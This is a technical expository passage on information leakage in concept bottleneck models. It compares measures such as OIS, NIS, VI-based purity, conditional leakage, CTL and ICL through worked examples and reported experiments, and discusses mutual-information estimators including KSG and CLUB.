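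To test whether the measures could detect hidden information, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed two sets of soft scores for 3,000 examples with five correlated binary concepts. In the pure set, each score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four labels. Any one score determined all five labels, yet thresholding at 0.5 still gave perfect concept accuracy.

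| Measure | Pure set | Impure set | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.69 | 22.58 | lower |
| NIS | 66.25 | 72.36 | lower |
| MIG | 99.93 | 99.93 | higher |
| SAP | 48.74 | 48.83 | higher |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99 | 99.50 | higher |

Only the two new scores changed by more than half a point. The MIG failed because of how it was estimated, since exact mutual information would give a gap of 0 for the impure set, where every score determines every label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information with a histogram of 20 bins. Over a range from 0 to 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, the same width as the range that contained all 16 slices, so the histogram could hardly capture the hidden code.

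The OIS also missed much of it. With this degree of correlation, any two labels agree about 58% of the time, so ideal helpers would have raised 20 entries of the matrix from 0.58 to 1 and produced an OIS of about 75%. The actual helpers, which had 32 hidden units and trained for 25 epochs, produced 22.58%. The OIS therefore measures the information that a small network can extract in a short training run. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that helpers with more than 32 units gave nearly the same OIS on images of simple shapes, but those images did not contain a code this fine.

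In their comparison of trained models, CBMs that passed logits to the head were less pure than those that passed soft scores, although the NIS did not show this on one of the datasets. Ordinary CBMs had the lowest OIS, while concept whitening, which forces its axes to be uncorrelated, had an OIS at least as high as that of methods trained without concept labels.

Reducing the size of the concept encoder raised a CBM's OIS and lowered its concept accuracy. Errors alone raise the OIS, so this does not show that small networks hide more information. In a test that avoids this problem, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of the training images a background shade that indicated the class. The resulting CBM predicted concepts on clean images about as accurately as a normally trained one but was much worse at the task, and both its impurity scores were higher.

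Higher impurity was also associated with harmful interventions. Replacing concept scores with true labels raised task accuracy in a CBM with soft scores but lowered it in a CBM with logits, which had higher OIS and NIS. The same pattern appeared in two logit models that differed only in the size of the task head.

### Objections to the impurity scores

Parisini and colleagues argue that a measure of leakage should be zero for hard CBMs, which train the encoder separately from the head and pass the head only 0s and 1s. The OIS was above zero for hard CBMs on every dataset they tried, and was similar to its values for soft and logit models with considerable leakage. Some of the score may reflect concept error, which the OIS includes by design, but a user who sees only the total cannot tell an inaccurate model from a leaky one.

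Their second objection is that the OIS varies widely across repeated computations for the same model, because each computation trains new helpers. They compared three pairs of models that had nearly identical accuracy but responded differently to interventions. In one pair, both models had perfect concept and task accuracy on images of coloured 3D shapes. When true labels replaced all the concept scores, one model's task head was as accurate as a head trained on true labels, and the other's was 67 percentage points less accurate. The confidence intervals of the OIS were too wide to distinguish the models in any pair.

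Parisini and colleagues then trained dozens of models on each of eight datasets and correlated the OIS with this loss of accuracy. The correlation ranged from −0.06 for skin lesions to 0.82 for the 3D shapes. Their own measure of extra task information, concepts-task leakage (CTL), had a higher correlation than the OIS on all eight datasets. Their interconcept leakage score (ICL), which is closer in purpose to the OIS, had a higher correlation than the OIS on five. The benchmark favours CTL to some extent, because a loss of task accuracy depends most directly on hidden information about the task.

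The NIS did worse, as it was high for hard CBMs on every dataset and tended to be lower for the leakier model in each pair. Its sensitivity to correlated labels and ordinary errors may partly explain this. Both scores are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

Neither the OIS nor the NIS shows which part of an image a network uses. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compares networks with three and seven layers, trained on images of two objects. The networks differed greatly in how much their concept predictions depended on regions unrelated to the concept, but both scores indicated no impurity in either network.

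### Purity from variation of information

The purity score that Alshami and colleagues introduced in CBM-Bench does not require helper networks. It uses the variation of information between two variables,

VI(A, B) = H(A | B) + H(B | A)

which is the uncertainty that remains about each variable once the other is known, added together. VI is 0 if each variable determines the other. For every label and every learned score, Alshami and colleagues convert VI into an agreement of 1/(1 + VI), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as VI grows. The purity of a concept is the agreement of its best-matching score minus that of the second-best, and the model's purity is the average over concepts.

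Suppose two independent concepts are each present in half of all images, and the model's hard scores for both are perfect. Each label has a VI of 0 with its own score and 1 + 1 = 2 bits with the other, so the agreements are 1 and 1/3 and the purity is 0.67. With natural logarithms, the VI of 2 bits would become 1.39 and the purity would be 0.58, so purity values are comparable only when VI is measured in the same unit.

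Unlike the concept alignment score, VI penalises extra information. The earlier "red wing" score also identifies the species, so 7.36 bits of uncertainty about the score remain once the label is known, and the agreement is only 0.12. Random variation in a soft score can also lower the agreement if the entropy estimate separates the score's values finely enough. Part of the higher purity that Alshami and colleagues found for hard models may therefore come from the formula.

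The purity score also does not depend on how the learned concepts are named. Swapping the "red wing" and "red belly" scores raises the OIS but leaves the purity unchanged, because each label still has one perfect match.

The highest attainable purity depends on the labels. The table gives the purity of a model with two concepts and perfect hard scores.

| The two labels | VI between them (bits) | Purity |
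|---|---|---|
| Independent, each present in 50% of images | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Independent, each present in 5% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Each present in 50%, agreeing in 98% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Each present in 50%, agreeing in 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Rare concepts have low purity because their labels have so little entropy that even unrelated labels are close in VI. In the training images that Alshami and colleagues took from Pascal-Part, a collection of photographs with labelled object parts, one part appears in only 4 of 2,358 images and another in 6. For parts this rare, even a perfect model has a purity of at most 0.04.

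Nearly identical labels have the same effect even when they are common. In the same images, 932 show a left eye and 933 a right eye. If only one photograph showed one eye without the other, a perfect model's purity would be at most 0.01 for both concepts. If 39 did, the limit would be about 0.20. Computing the purity of the true labels first would give the limit for any dataset. The OIS makes a similar correction and is 0 for perfect eye scores. But when the labels are this similar, it is also almost 0 if the left-eye and right-eye scores are swapped.

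## Extra information hidden in concept scores

A concept score can help with a task even when its concept is unrelated to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed every four and five, then trained a CBM to predict whether a digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both labels were "absent" for every remaining image, so a head that used the labels could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The head that used the soft scores was 69% accurate on new images.

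### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

The training was sequential, so the parity task could not have shaped the scores. The extra information arose because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "absent" and "present". On the "is a four" concept, a nine that resembles a four might score 0.1 and a zero 0.001. Both scores correctly indicate "absent", but the head can use the difference between them. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

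Mahinpei and colleagues then repeated the test, replacing the concepts "four" and "five" with meaningless ones. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. The images showed the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to predict parity.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
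|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. The hard values also beat guessing, because even an arbitrary boundary tends to put more of some digits on one side, but that information is already in the labels. The extra information in the soft scores accounts for the difference between the two columns, which grows from 3 to 14 percentage points.

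The amount of extra information in concept scores depends on the encoder's design. In a synthetic task with three mutually exclusive concepts, the concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. Sequentially trained scores reached 95.9% without a sigmoid and 89.5% with one. A concept bottleneck model's task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task. Decorrelating the representations did not remove the extra information. After concept whitening, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the axes.

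Later work found the same effect in models built on large pretrained networks. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the learned concepts with random projections of the network's internal values. Models using learned concepts were only slightly more accurate than models using the same number of random projections. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) tests whether arranging concepts in a tree of smaller bottlenecks helps. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tree reached only 75% accuracy, while an ordinary CBM did better with the same number of concepts. With four times as many concepts, the tree came close to the ordinary CBM.

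### Training on shuffled concept labels

Any architecture can be tested with random concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) shuffled the concept labels across the training images, so that each image had the full label list of another image, and retrained each model. The concepts kept their frequencies and correlations but had no connection to the images or the task, so a model that predicts only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance.

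Chance accuracy on CIFAR-100's 100 classes is 1%. A hard CBM and Park's own model, which both pass binary concepts to the head, scored 1.0%. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concept logits, scored 5.0%. A label-free CBM, which learns continuous concept scores from CLIP's similarity between images and concept names, scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% with the correct similarities, so the meaning of its concepts contributed nothing measurable to its accuracy.

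The shuffled-concept test is easier for models with binary concepts. When labels are unrelated to images, an encoder does best by outputting each concept's overall frequency for every image. Binary values derived from this constant output contain no information about the image, but a head with continuous inputs can still use small variations around it. The label-free CBM would magnify such variations because it rescales its scores to a standard size before the head receives them. The test therefore shows how much information an architecture can pass when its concepts are useless. It does not measure how much a model trained on correct labels passes, because the test uses a separate model retrained on shuffled labels.

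### Conditional leakage

Measuring the leakage of a particular model requires a definition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as the information that the soft scores provide about the task label when the concept labels are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c and ĉ stand for all the labels and all the scores together, and the result is in bits. In the digit example the labels never vary, so conditional leakage is I(y; ĉ). An accuracy of 69% on a balanced yes-or-no task leaves at most 0.893 bits of uncertainty about y, so the two scores leaked at least 0.107 bits.

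*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* uses the same definition and estimates leakage as the difference in average loss between two classifiers, one that predicts y from the concept labels alone and one that predicts it from the labels and the scores. The researchers tested this on synthetic data in which some input features determined the concept labels, while the others affected only the scores and the task label. As they moved features from the second group to the first, less information remained to leak, and the estimate fell in nearly all configurations. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be, because information is hard to estimate from limited data. The paper also suggests dividing the measure by I(y; x | c), the most that any score computed from the input could leak, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

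Ragkousis and Parbhoo approximate the same quantity with decision trees, which show where the leakage occurs. They first fit a tree that predicts the task from the true concept labels. All images in a leaf of this tree have the same labels for the concepts on the path to it. They then check whether the soft scores of those concepts can split the leaf further, with the same minimum leaf size. Suppose a leaf contains 50 crows and 50 ravens, an entropy of 1 bit. If splitting it at a "black wing" score of 0.9 gives one group with 40 crows and 10 ravens and another with 10 crows and 40 ravens, each group has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The score has therefore leaked 0.278 bits for the birds in that leaf.

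Conditional leakage is always zero if the concept labels determine the task label, because H(y | c) is then zero. The species-level labels in the usual version of CUB do determine it, so every model has zero conditional leakage on them, even if each of its scores encodes the species, and the normalised version would be 0 divided by 0. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on CUB's original concept labels for individual photographs identified only 37.5% of species correctly. Those labels leave a lot of room for leakage, so a model's result can depend almost entirely on which labels the researcher chooses.

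### Excess information: CTL and ICL

Parisini and colleagues compare each score with its own label instead. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

The first fraction is the share of the task label's entropy that the score removes, and the second is the share that the concept label removes. The model's CTL is the average over its k concepts. If the difference is negative, the score contains less information about the task than the concept label does. Parisini and colleagues count this as poor concept learning rather than leakage.

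Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares the information that two scores share with the information that their labels share:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

The model's ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts. Both measures range from 0 to 1 and have no unit. Parisini and colleagues say that one model leaks more than another if both of its measures are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is statistically the same. Their criterion does not rank the models when one measure is higher and the other is lower.

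Other researchers have adopted these measures, sometimes with changes. Alshami and colleagues use CTL without ICL. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained several CBMs to give different concept scores and used both measures to check whether this increased leakage. It found no increase, with an average CTL of 0.157 compared with 0.184 for the baseline.

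*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms of ICL by the entropies of the scores, which can change the result. Suppose two labels each have 1 bit of entropy and share 0.278 bits of information, while their scores each have 2 bits of entropy and share 0.5 bits. The original formula gives 0.5/2 − 0.278/1 = −0.028, so ICL is 0 even though the scores share more information than the labels. The paper's formula gives (0.5 − 0.278)/2 ≈ 0.11.

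Espinosa Zarlenga defines interconcept leakage as I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ), which compares one concept's score with the other concept's label. ICL compares the two scores with each other and has the same value in both directions, so only the label-based definition shows which score contains the extra information.

### Two cases in which the definitions disagree

The following two constructed examples return to the independent concepts "red wing" (c1) and "red belly" (c2), each present in half of all birds.

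In the first, the task is again OR. The score for "red belly" equals its label. The score for "red wing" is 0.9 if the wing is red, 0.4 if only the belly is red, and 0.1 if neither is.

| c1 | c2 | y | ĉ1 | ĉ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Thresholding at 0.5 recovers every label, so concept accuracy is perfect. However, the "red wing" score also determines y, which is 0 only when the score is 0.1. It therefore has the full 0.811 bits of mutual information with y, while its label has only 0.311. So

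CTL₁ = (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811 = 0.62

The "red belly" score has no excess, and the model's average CTL is 0.31. For ICL, the "red wing" score reveals the belly's colour in the half of birds without red wings, which amounts to 0.5 bits. The entropies of the scores are 1.5 bits and 1 bit, and the labels share nothing, so

ICL = 0.5/√(1.5 × 1) = 0.41

Conditional leakage is zero, because c1 and c2 together already determine y.

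In the second example, the task label is a fair coin flip u unrelated to either concept. Let r be another independent fair bit that the network can compute from the photograph, such as whether the background is light. The "red wing" score encodes c1 and r, and the "red belly" score encodes c2 and r XOR u. Small shifts in the scores can carry the extra bits. For example, depending on r, the "red wing" score could be 0.95 or 0.85 when the wing is red and 0.15 or 0.05 when it is not.

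Concept accuracy is again perfect. The first score contains no information about u, since r is independent of u. The second contains none either, since r XOR u is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of u. CTL is therefore 0. The two scores are also independent, so ICL is 0. But a head that receives both scores can combine r with r XOR u to recover u exactly. Conditional leakage is therefore 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the task.

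| | CTL | ICL | Conditional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red wing" score also reveals the belly | 0.31 (0.62 for "red wing") | 0.41 | 0 bits |
| Two scores jointly encode an outside bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Two identities explain the disagreement. They hold whenever the scores determine their labels, as they do here:

I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) = I(y; ĉᵢ | cᵢ)

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c)

The left side of the first relation is CTL before normalisation. CTL therefore measures what one score adds to its own label, and it misses information that exists only in combinations of scores. Conditional leakage measures what all the scores add to all the labels, but it misses information that another concept's label already provides.

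The first example is closer to what happens in practice. Parisini and colleagues trained soft CBMs on the same OR task with two concepts. When concept supervision was weak, the first concept's scores were distributed more like the task label than like the concept. The second example needs a code spread across two scores. For a network that could detect u, storing u in one score would probably be easier, and CTL would then detect it.

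CTL can also miss leakage when scores are inaccurate. Suppose a task has four equally likely classes, determined by c1 and one other bit. If the score for c1 is wrong at random 10% of the time, it loses 0.469 bits of information about c1. The score could then encode up to 0.469 bits about the other bit with a CTL of 0, because the gain cancels the loss. Conditional leakage would measure all of this extra information.

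### Information that both definitions leave out

Both definitions treat the concept labels as correct, so neither detects task information in the labels themselves. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in a model called VLG-CBM with random words and found that the model could still classify images correctly from one or two of these concepts. The standard procedure assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images from those classes, so a label can reveal the class regardless of the concept's name. A score that copied such a label would have no leakage under either definition.

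Errors in the labels have the opposite effect. If an annotator missed some red wings and the network detected them, its score could contain more information about the species than the label does. Under both definitions, this improvement would count as leakage.

The measures also do not account for how the model makes its prediction. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM, each from a single training run. The energy-based model's value is low because the model predicts the task label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore do not explain its predictions, even if they contain little extra information.

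### CTL and ICL compared with intervention results

Parisini and colleagues tested CTL and ICL against intervention loss, the standard also used for the oracle impurity score (OIS). Intervention loss is the accuracy of a head trained on the true labels minus the accuracy of the model's own head on the same labels.

The three pairs of models that the OIS could not distinguish show that ordinary accuracy reveals little. The first pair used synthetic tabular data, and the other two used images of 2D and 3D shapes.

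| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Tabular | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| Solid shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Solid shapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

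CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in every pair, with little variation between repeated computations. Unlike the OIS, neither measure differed significantly from zero for hard CBMs on any dataset.

The larger test used soft and logit CBMs with many values of λ. The table shows the correlation of each measure with intervention loss.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
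| Tabular, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Solid shapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Solid shapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a statistically significant correlation with intervention loss on all eight datasets. The correlation was lowest, at 0.49, on the skin lesions, the only medical data, where CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in intervention loss. All three measures did worse when the concepts were correlated, as they usually are in real data. The models also differed widely in λ, which affects both leakage and intervention loss. Predicting differences between models trained with the same λ may be harder.

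Parisini and colleagues describe intervention loss as having "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity", meaning that a high loss always indicates leakage but a low loss does not rule it out. In the OR example, suppose one head predicts y = 1 whenever the "red wing" score is above 0.25 and ignores the belly. It is always right on the model's own scores, but with true labels it fails for birds whose only red part is the belly, which gives a loss of 0.25. A head that instead predicts y = 1 when either score is above 0.5 would have a loss of 0. Both heads use the same scores, with the same CTL, but only the first depends on the hidden information.

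Even the claim of perfect specificity is doubtful. A head trained on logits may have learned from values such as −6 and 5. If the replacement values are on a different scale, its accuracy could fall for that reason alone. A measure that detected leakage perfectly would therefore not have a correlation of 1 with intervention loss, and the figures in the table don't measure how close CTL comes to perfect detection.

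### Causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to study four causes of leakage. The first is weak concept supervision. Raising λ, the weight of the concept loss, reduced leakage in both soft and logit CBMs, but only to a minimum above zero. At very high values of λ, leakage rose again on the solid shapes, and on the tabular data only three of every five training runs reached 90% task accuracy with λ at 10 or more. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* also reports a preliminary test on synthetic data in which conditional leakage fell as λ rose.

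Another cause is a representation with more capacity than the concept needs. For yes-or-no concepts, logit CBMs had a higher minimum leakage than soft CBMs on every dataset. A logit and its soft score contain the same information, so the difference must come from what the encoders learned or from errors in the estimates.

When the concept set is incomplete, a network can predict the task label better by encoding extra information in its concept scores. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from five datasets, including 90 of the 112 in CUB, and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a CBM to decide whether at least two of three independent concepts were present, but gave it labels for only two of them. Those two concepts alone allow an accuracy of at most 75% and an AUC of at most 0.875. The CBM reached an AUC of 0.999, and each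 of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled third unit did not reliably separate the missing concept from the others. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage of this kind is useful, but this is disputed.

The last cause of leakage is a head that is too simple for the task. Many CBMs use a linear head because its weights are easy to inspect, but a weighted sum of the true concept labels cannot represent every rule. When Parisini and colleagues changed three tasks so that a linear head could reach only 69% to 86% accuracy using the true concept labels, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons.

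The XOR task shows how a network can get around such a limit. No linear head can exceed 75% accuracy when its inputs are the true concept labels. But suppose the head predicts 1 if the concept scores sum to more than 1.25, and the scores are as follows.

| c1 | c2 | y = c1 XOR c2 | ĉ1 | ĉ2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
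| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

Every concept score is on the correct side of 0.5, and every prediction is right. Each score has a different value in every row, so either score alone determines both concepts and the answer y, and CTL and ICL are both 1. If a user replaces the scores with the true labels, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head is right only in the first row. Conditional leakage is zero because the true labels determine y.

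A model can reach lower accuracy from the true labels if its head is too simple or its concept list is too short. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on those labels before building the model, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible head succeeds where the linear one fails, the linear head was too simple. If no head succeeds, the concept set is probably incomplete.

### Leakage in concept embedding models

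A CEM's head receives vectors, and mutual information estimates have different biases for vectors than for single numbers. Parisini and colleagues therefore computed I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) for each concept's vector, averaged it over concepts, and compared the averages between models, without subtracting the label's information from the vector's as CTL would require.

CEMs whose vectors contained more task information were more accurate at the task, while concept accuracy showed no such relationship. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs depend heavily on leakage for their performance. They also cite earlier evidence that removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts hardly changes a CEM's accuracy.

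Stronger concept supervision affected the CEM differently from CBMs. As λ rose, CTL and ICL fell for the CEM's concept probabilities, but its vectors became more informative about the labels of other concepts. Someone who applied the measures only to the probabilities would therefore conclude that leakage was disappearing. Some of the increase in the vectors may be legitimate where labels are correlated, but the measure cannot separate this from leakage unless it subtracts the information that a concept's own label gives about the other labels.

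Parisini and colleagues also identified what they call alignment leakage. A correct intervention selects the vector ĉ⁺ for a bird with red wings and ĉ⁻ for a bird without them. RandInt makes such interventions during training, so the network can improve its results by putting more task information into whichever vector the true label will select. The measure subtracts the task information in the unselected vectors from that in the selected ones, sums the differences for ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻, and ranges from −2 to 2. It was clearly above zero on the tabular data and CUB, and highest with strong concept supervision and frequent interventions, but alignment leakage did not appear on the other three datasets.

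When alignment leakage is present, correcting a concept can raise task accuracy simply because the head receives a more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues found CEMs with severe leakage and an intervention loss of zero, so intervention loss, the standard they used to validate CTL and ICL for CBMs, does not work for CEMs.

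## Estimating mutual information from finite data

Every leakage measure is defined in terms of probabilities that a trained network does not provide. A researcher has to estimate the mutual information from a few thousand photographs with their scores and labels, and the result can depend heavily on the estimator.

Simple counting fails for soft scores because hardly any two photographs have exactly the same score. Each value would seem to identify a species, and even a random number would appear to contain all 7.64 bits about the species. Grouping scores into bins avoids this but can make the estimate too low or too high. Bins too wide to separate the values of a hidden code miss it, as the 20-bin histogram did in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' test. Narrower bins hold fewer photographs each, so chance patterns inflate the estimate more. Even with 20 bins, CUB's 11,788 photographs of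 200 species average only three per combination of bin and species, and chance alone would make an unrelated score seem to share about 0.25 bits with the species.

### Nearest-neighbour estimation

Parisini and colleagues compute CTL and ICL with an estimator that needs no bins, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004). It treats each photograph as a point whose coordinates are the two variables, such as the "red wing" and "red belly" scores. For N photographs, the steps are:

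1. Choose a small number k. For each photograph, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour, taking the larger of the two coordinate differences as the distance.
2. Count the other photographs whose "red wing" score differs by less than ε, whatever their "red belly" score. Call this n₁.
3. Count those whose "red belly" score differs by less than ε. Call this n₂.
4. Average over all photographs to get I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)⟩.

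Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Suppose N is 1,000, k is 3, and one bird has n₁ = n₂ = 19. If the scores were independent, about 19 × 19/1,000 = 0.36 birds would be this close on both. Three are, and this bird contributes 0.923 + 6.907 − 2 × 2.971 = 1.89 nats, or 2.7 bits.

For independent variables, the estimates of Kraskov and colleagues averaged within about 0.001 nats of zero in every case they tried, although they had no proof that this always holds. This is useful for measuring leakage, where it often matters most whether the mutual information is zero. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but loses fine detail, and they recommend values from 2 to 4. In one example with about 300 measurements of gene activity, the correlation implied at least 1.1 nats of mutual information, but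 setting k to 50 gave only about 0.7.

The estimator also underestimates mutual information when two variables determine each other almost completely. At least k − 1 neighbours are close on both coordinates, and the k-th is close on one, so the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1). For 1,000 photographs and k = 3, that ceiling is 8.2 bits, whatever the true value. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (2026) analyses the case where the true information grows with the logarithm of the sample size. In that case, the bias approaches a constant instead of zero, and a plot of relative error can hide it.

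The method also handles skewed variables poorly. It failed on one strongly skewed distribution until Kraskov and colleagues took logarithms of both variables. A well-trained CBM's soft scores cluster near 0 and 1, while its logits are more spread out, so the two can give different estimates even though their true mutual information is the same.

CTL pairs a score with a class label, which adds two problems for nearest-neighbour estimation. All photographs of one species have the same label, and these ties make neighbour counts inaccurate. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰. The numerical distance between labels, such as species 12 and 13, is also meaningless. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts nearest-neighbour estimation to data that combine both types of variable.

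The evidence on how well nearest-neighbour estimators work in high dimensions is mixed. Kraskov and colleagues' estimates matched theory in every dimension they tested, but these tests used 50,000 samples of Gaussian data and compared a vector with a single number. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) cites later evidence that nearest-neighbour and other older estimators become unreliable as the dimension grows. Estimates for a CEM's vectors should therefore be trusted less than estimates for single scores.

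### The difference between two classifiers' losses

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates conditional leakage as the difference in average loss between a classifier that receives only the concept labels c and one that also receives the scores ĉ. Temperature scaling first divides each classifier's logits by a constant so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The loss is −log of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct answer, averaged over test data. It estimates H(y | c) for the first classifier and H(y | ĉ, c) for the second. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.2 bits, the estimated leakage is 0.3 bits.

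Apart from sampling error, each loss is at least as large as the entropy it estimates, but McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the difference between two such losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the entropies. The estimate is too low, and can be negative, when the second classifier learns poorly from its larger set of inputs. It is too high when the first classifier cannot make full use of the labels. In the earlier XOR example, conditional leakage is zero, but the estimate would be 1 bit with linear classifiers, because they can only guess from the labels but can predict perfectly from the leaky scores.

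The synthetic tests had five task classes and used constructed concept scores instead of scores from a trained CBM. The first b features determined the concept labels and the rest formed the leakage term, so a higher b left fewer features to leak. The tests covered 30 values of b for each combination of the settings below, with five runs per configuration.

| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Examples | 500, 2,000, 10,000 |
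| Features | 500, 2,500 |
| Concepts | 50, 200 |
| Noise level | 0.5, 2 |

Estimates from XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, fell most steadily as b rose, although they fluctuated with many concepts and high noise. Estimates from a neural network with one hidden layer followed the trend well at low noise but became erratic at high noise. A random forest, which averages independently grown trees, often gave negative estimates or values that hardly changed with the amount of leakage. Larger datasets made the estimates more stable.

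The trend was also clearer with 2,500 features than with 500, possibly because adding features strengthens the leakage term relative to the noise. The classifiers received only the labels and scores, at most 400 numbers, and not the features, so the clearer trend is little evidence about high dimension.

The experiments tested only whether the estimate moved in the right direction. The researchers did not compute the true leakage in bits, so an estimator that always returned half the true value would have passed.

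The decision trees of Ragkousis and Parbhoo have a different bias. Splitting a group of photographs never gives a negative information gain on the photographs used to choose the split, and the best of many possible splits gains some information by chance. The method therefore overestimates the information gain unless the gain is confirmed on new photographs.

### CLUB, an upper bound used in training

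Some researchers add estimated mutual information to the training loss, for example to stop a residual channel from repeating the named concepts. An estimate that errs low is risky here, because training can reduce the estimate while leaving the information in place. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed an upper bound, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB). For two variables a and b,

CLUB(a; b) = average of log p(b | a) over real pairs − average of log p(b | a) over all pairings

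The second average is taken over all pairings of one example's a with any example's b. If a is informative about b, real pairs are much more probable than mismatched ones, and the difference between the two averages is large. The table shows the bound for two fair yes-or-no variables.

| How often a and b agree | Mutual information (bits) | CLUB (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
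| 90% | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 3.25 |

The CLUB bound is exact only for independent variables. In the last row it exceeds 1 bit, the maximum entropy of either variable, so CLUB works better as a penalty than as a measurement.

In practice p(b | a) is unknown, so a small network learns it. Training alternates between improving this network's predictions and adjusting the main model to lower the resulting CLUB value. With a learned p, CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. It is still zero for independent variables, but it can also be zero for dependent ones. For example, a network that ignored a would give real and mismatched pairs the same average, so CLUB would be zero however much information a and b shared.

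Cheng and colleagues tested CLUB on pairs of 20-dimensional vectors with true mutual information of 2 to 10 nats, in batches of 64. CLUB mostly overestimated the true value, three lower-bound methods mostly underestimated it, and CLUB had the smallest overall error. Half the tests used Gaussian data, which suited the Gaussian form of the learned p, and the other half used a cubic transformation of the same data.

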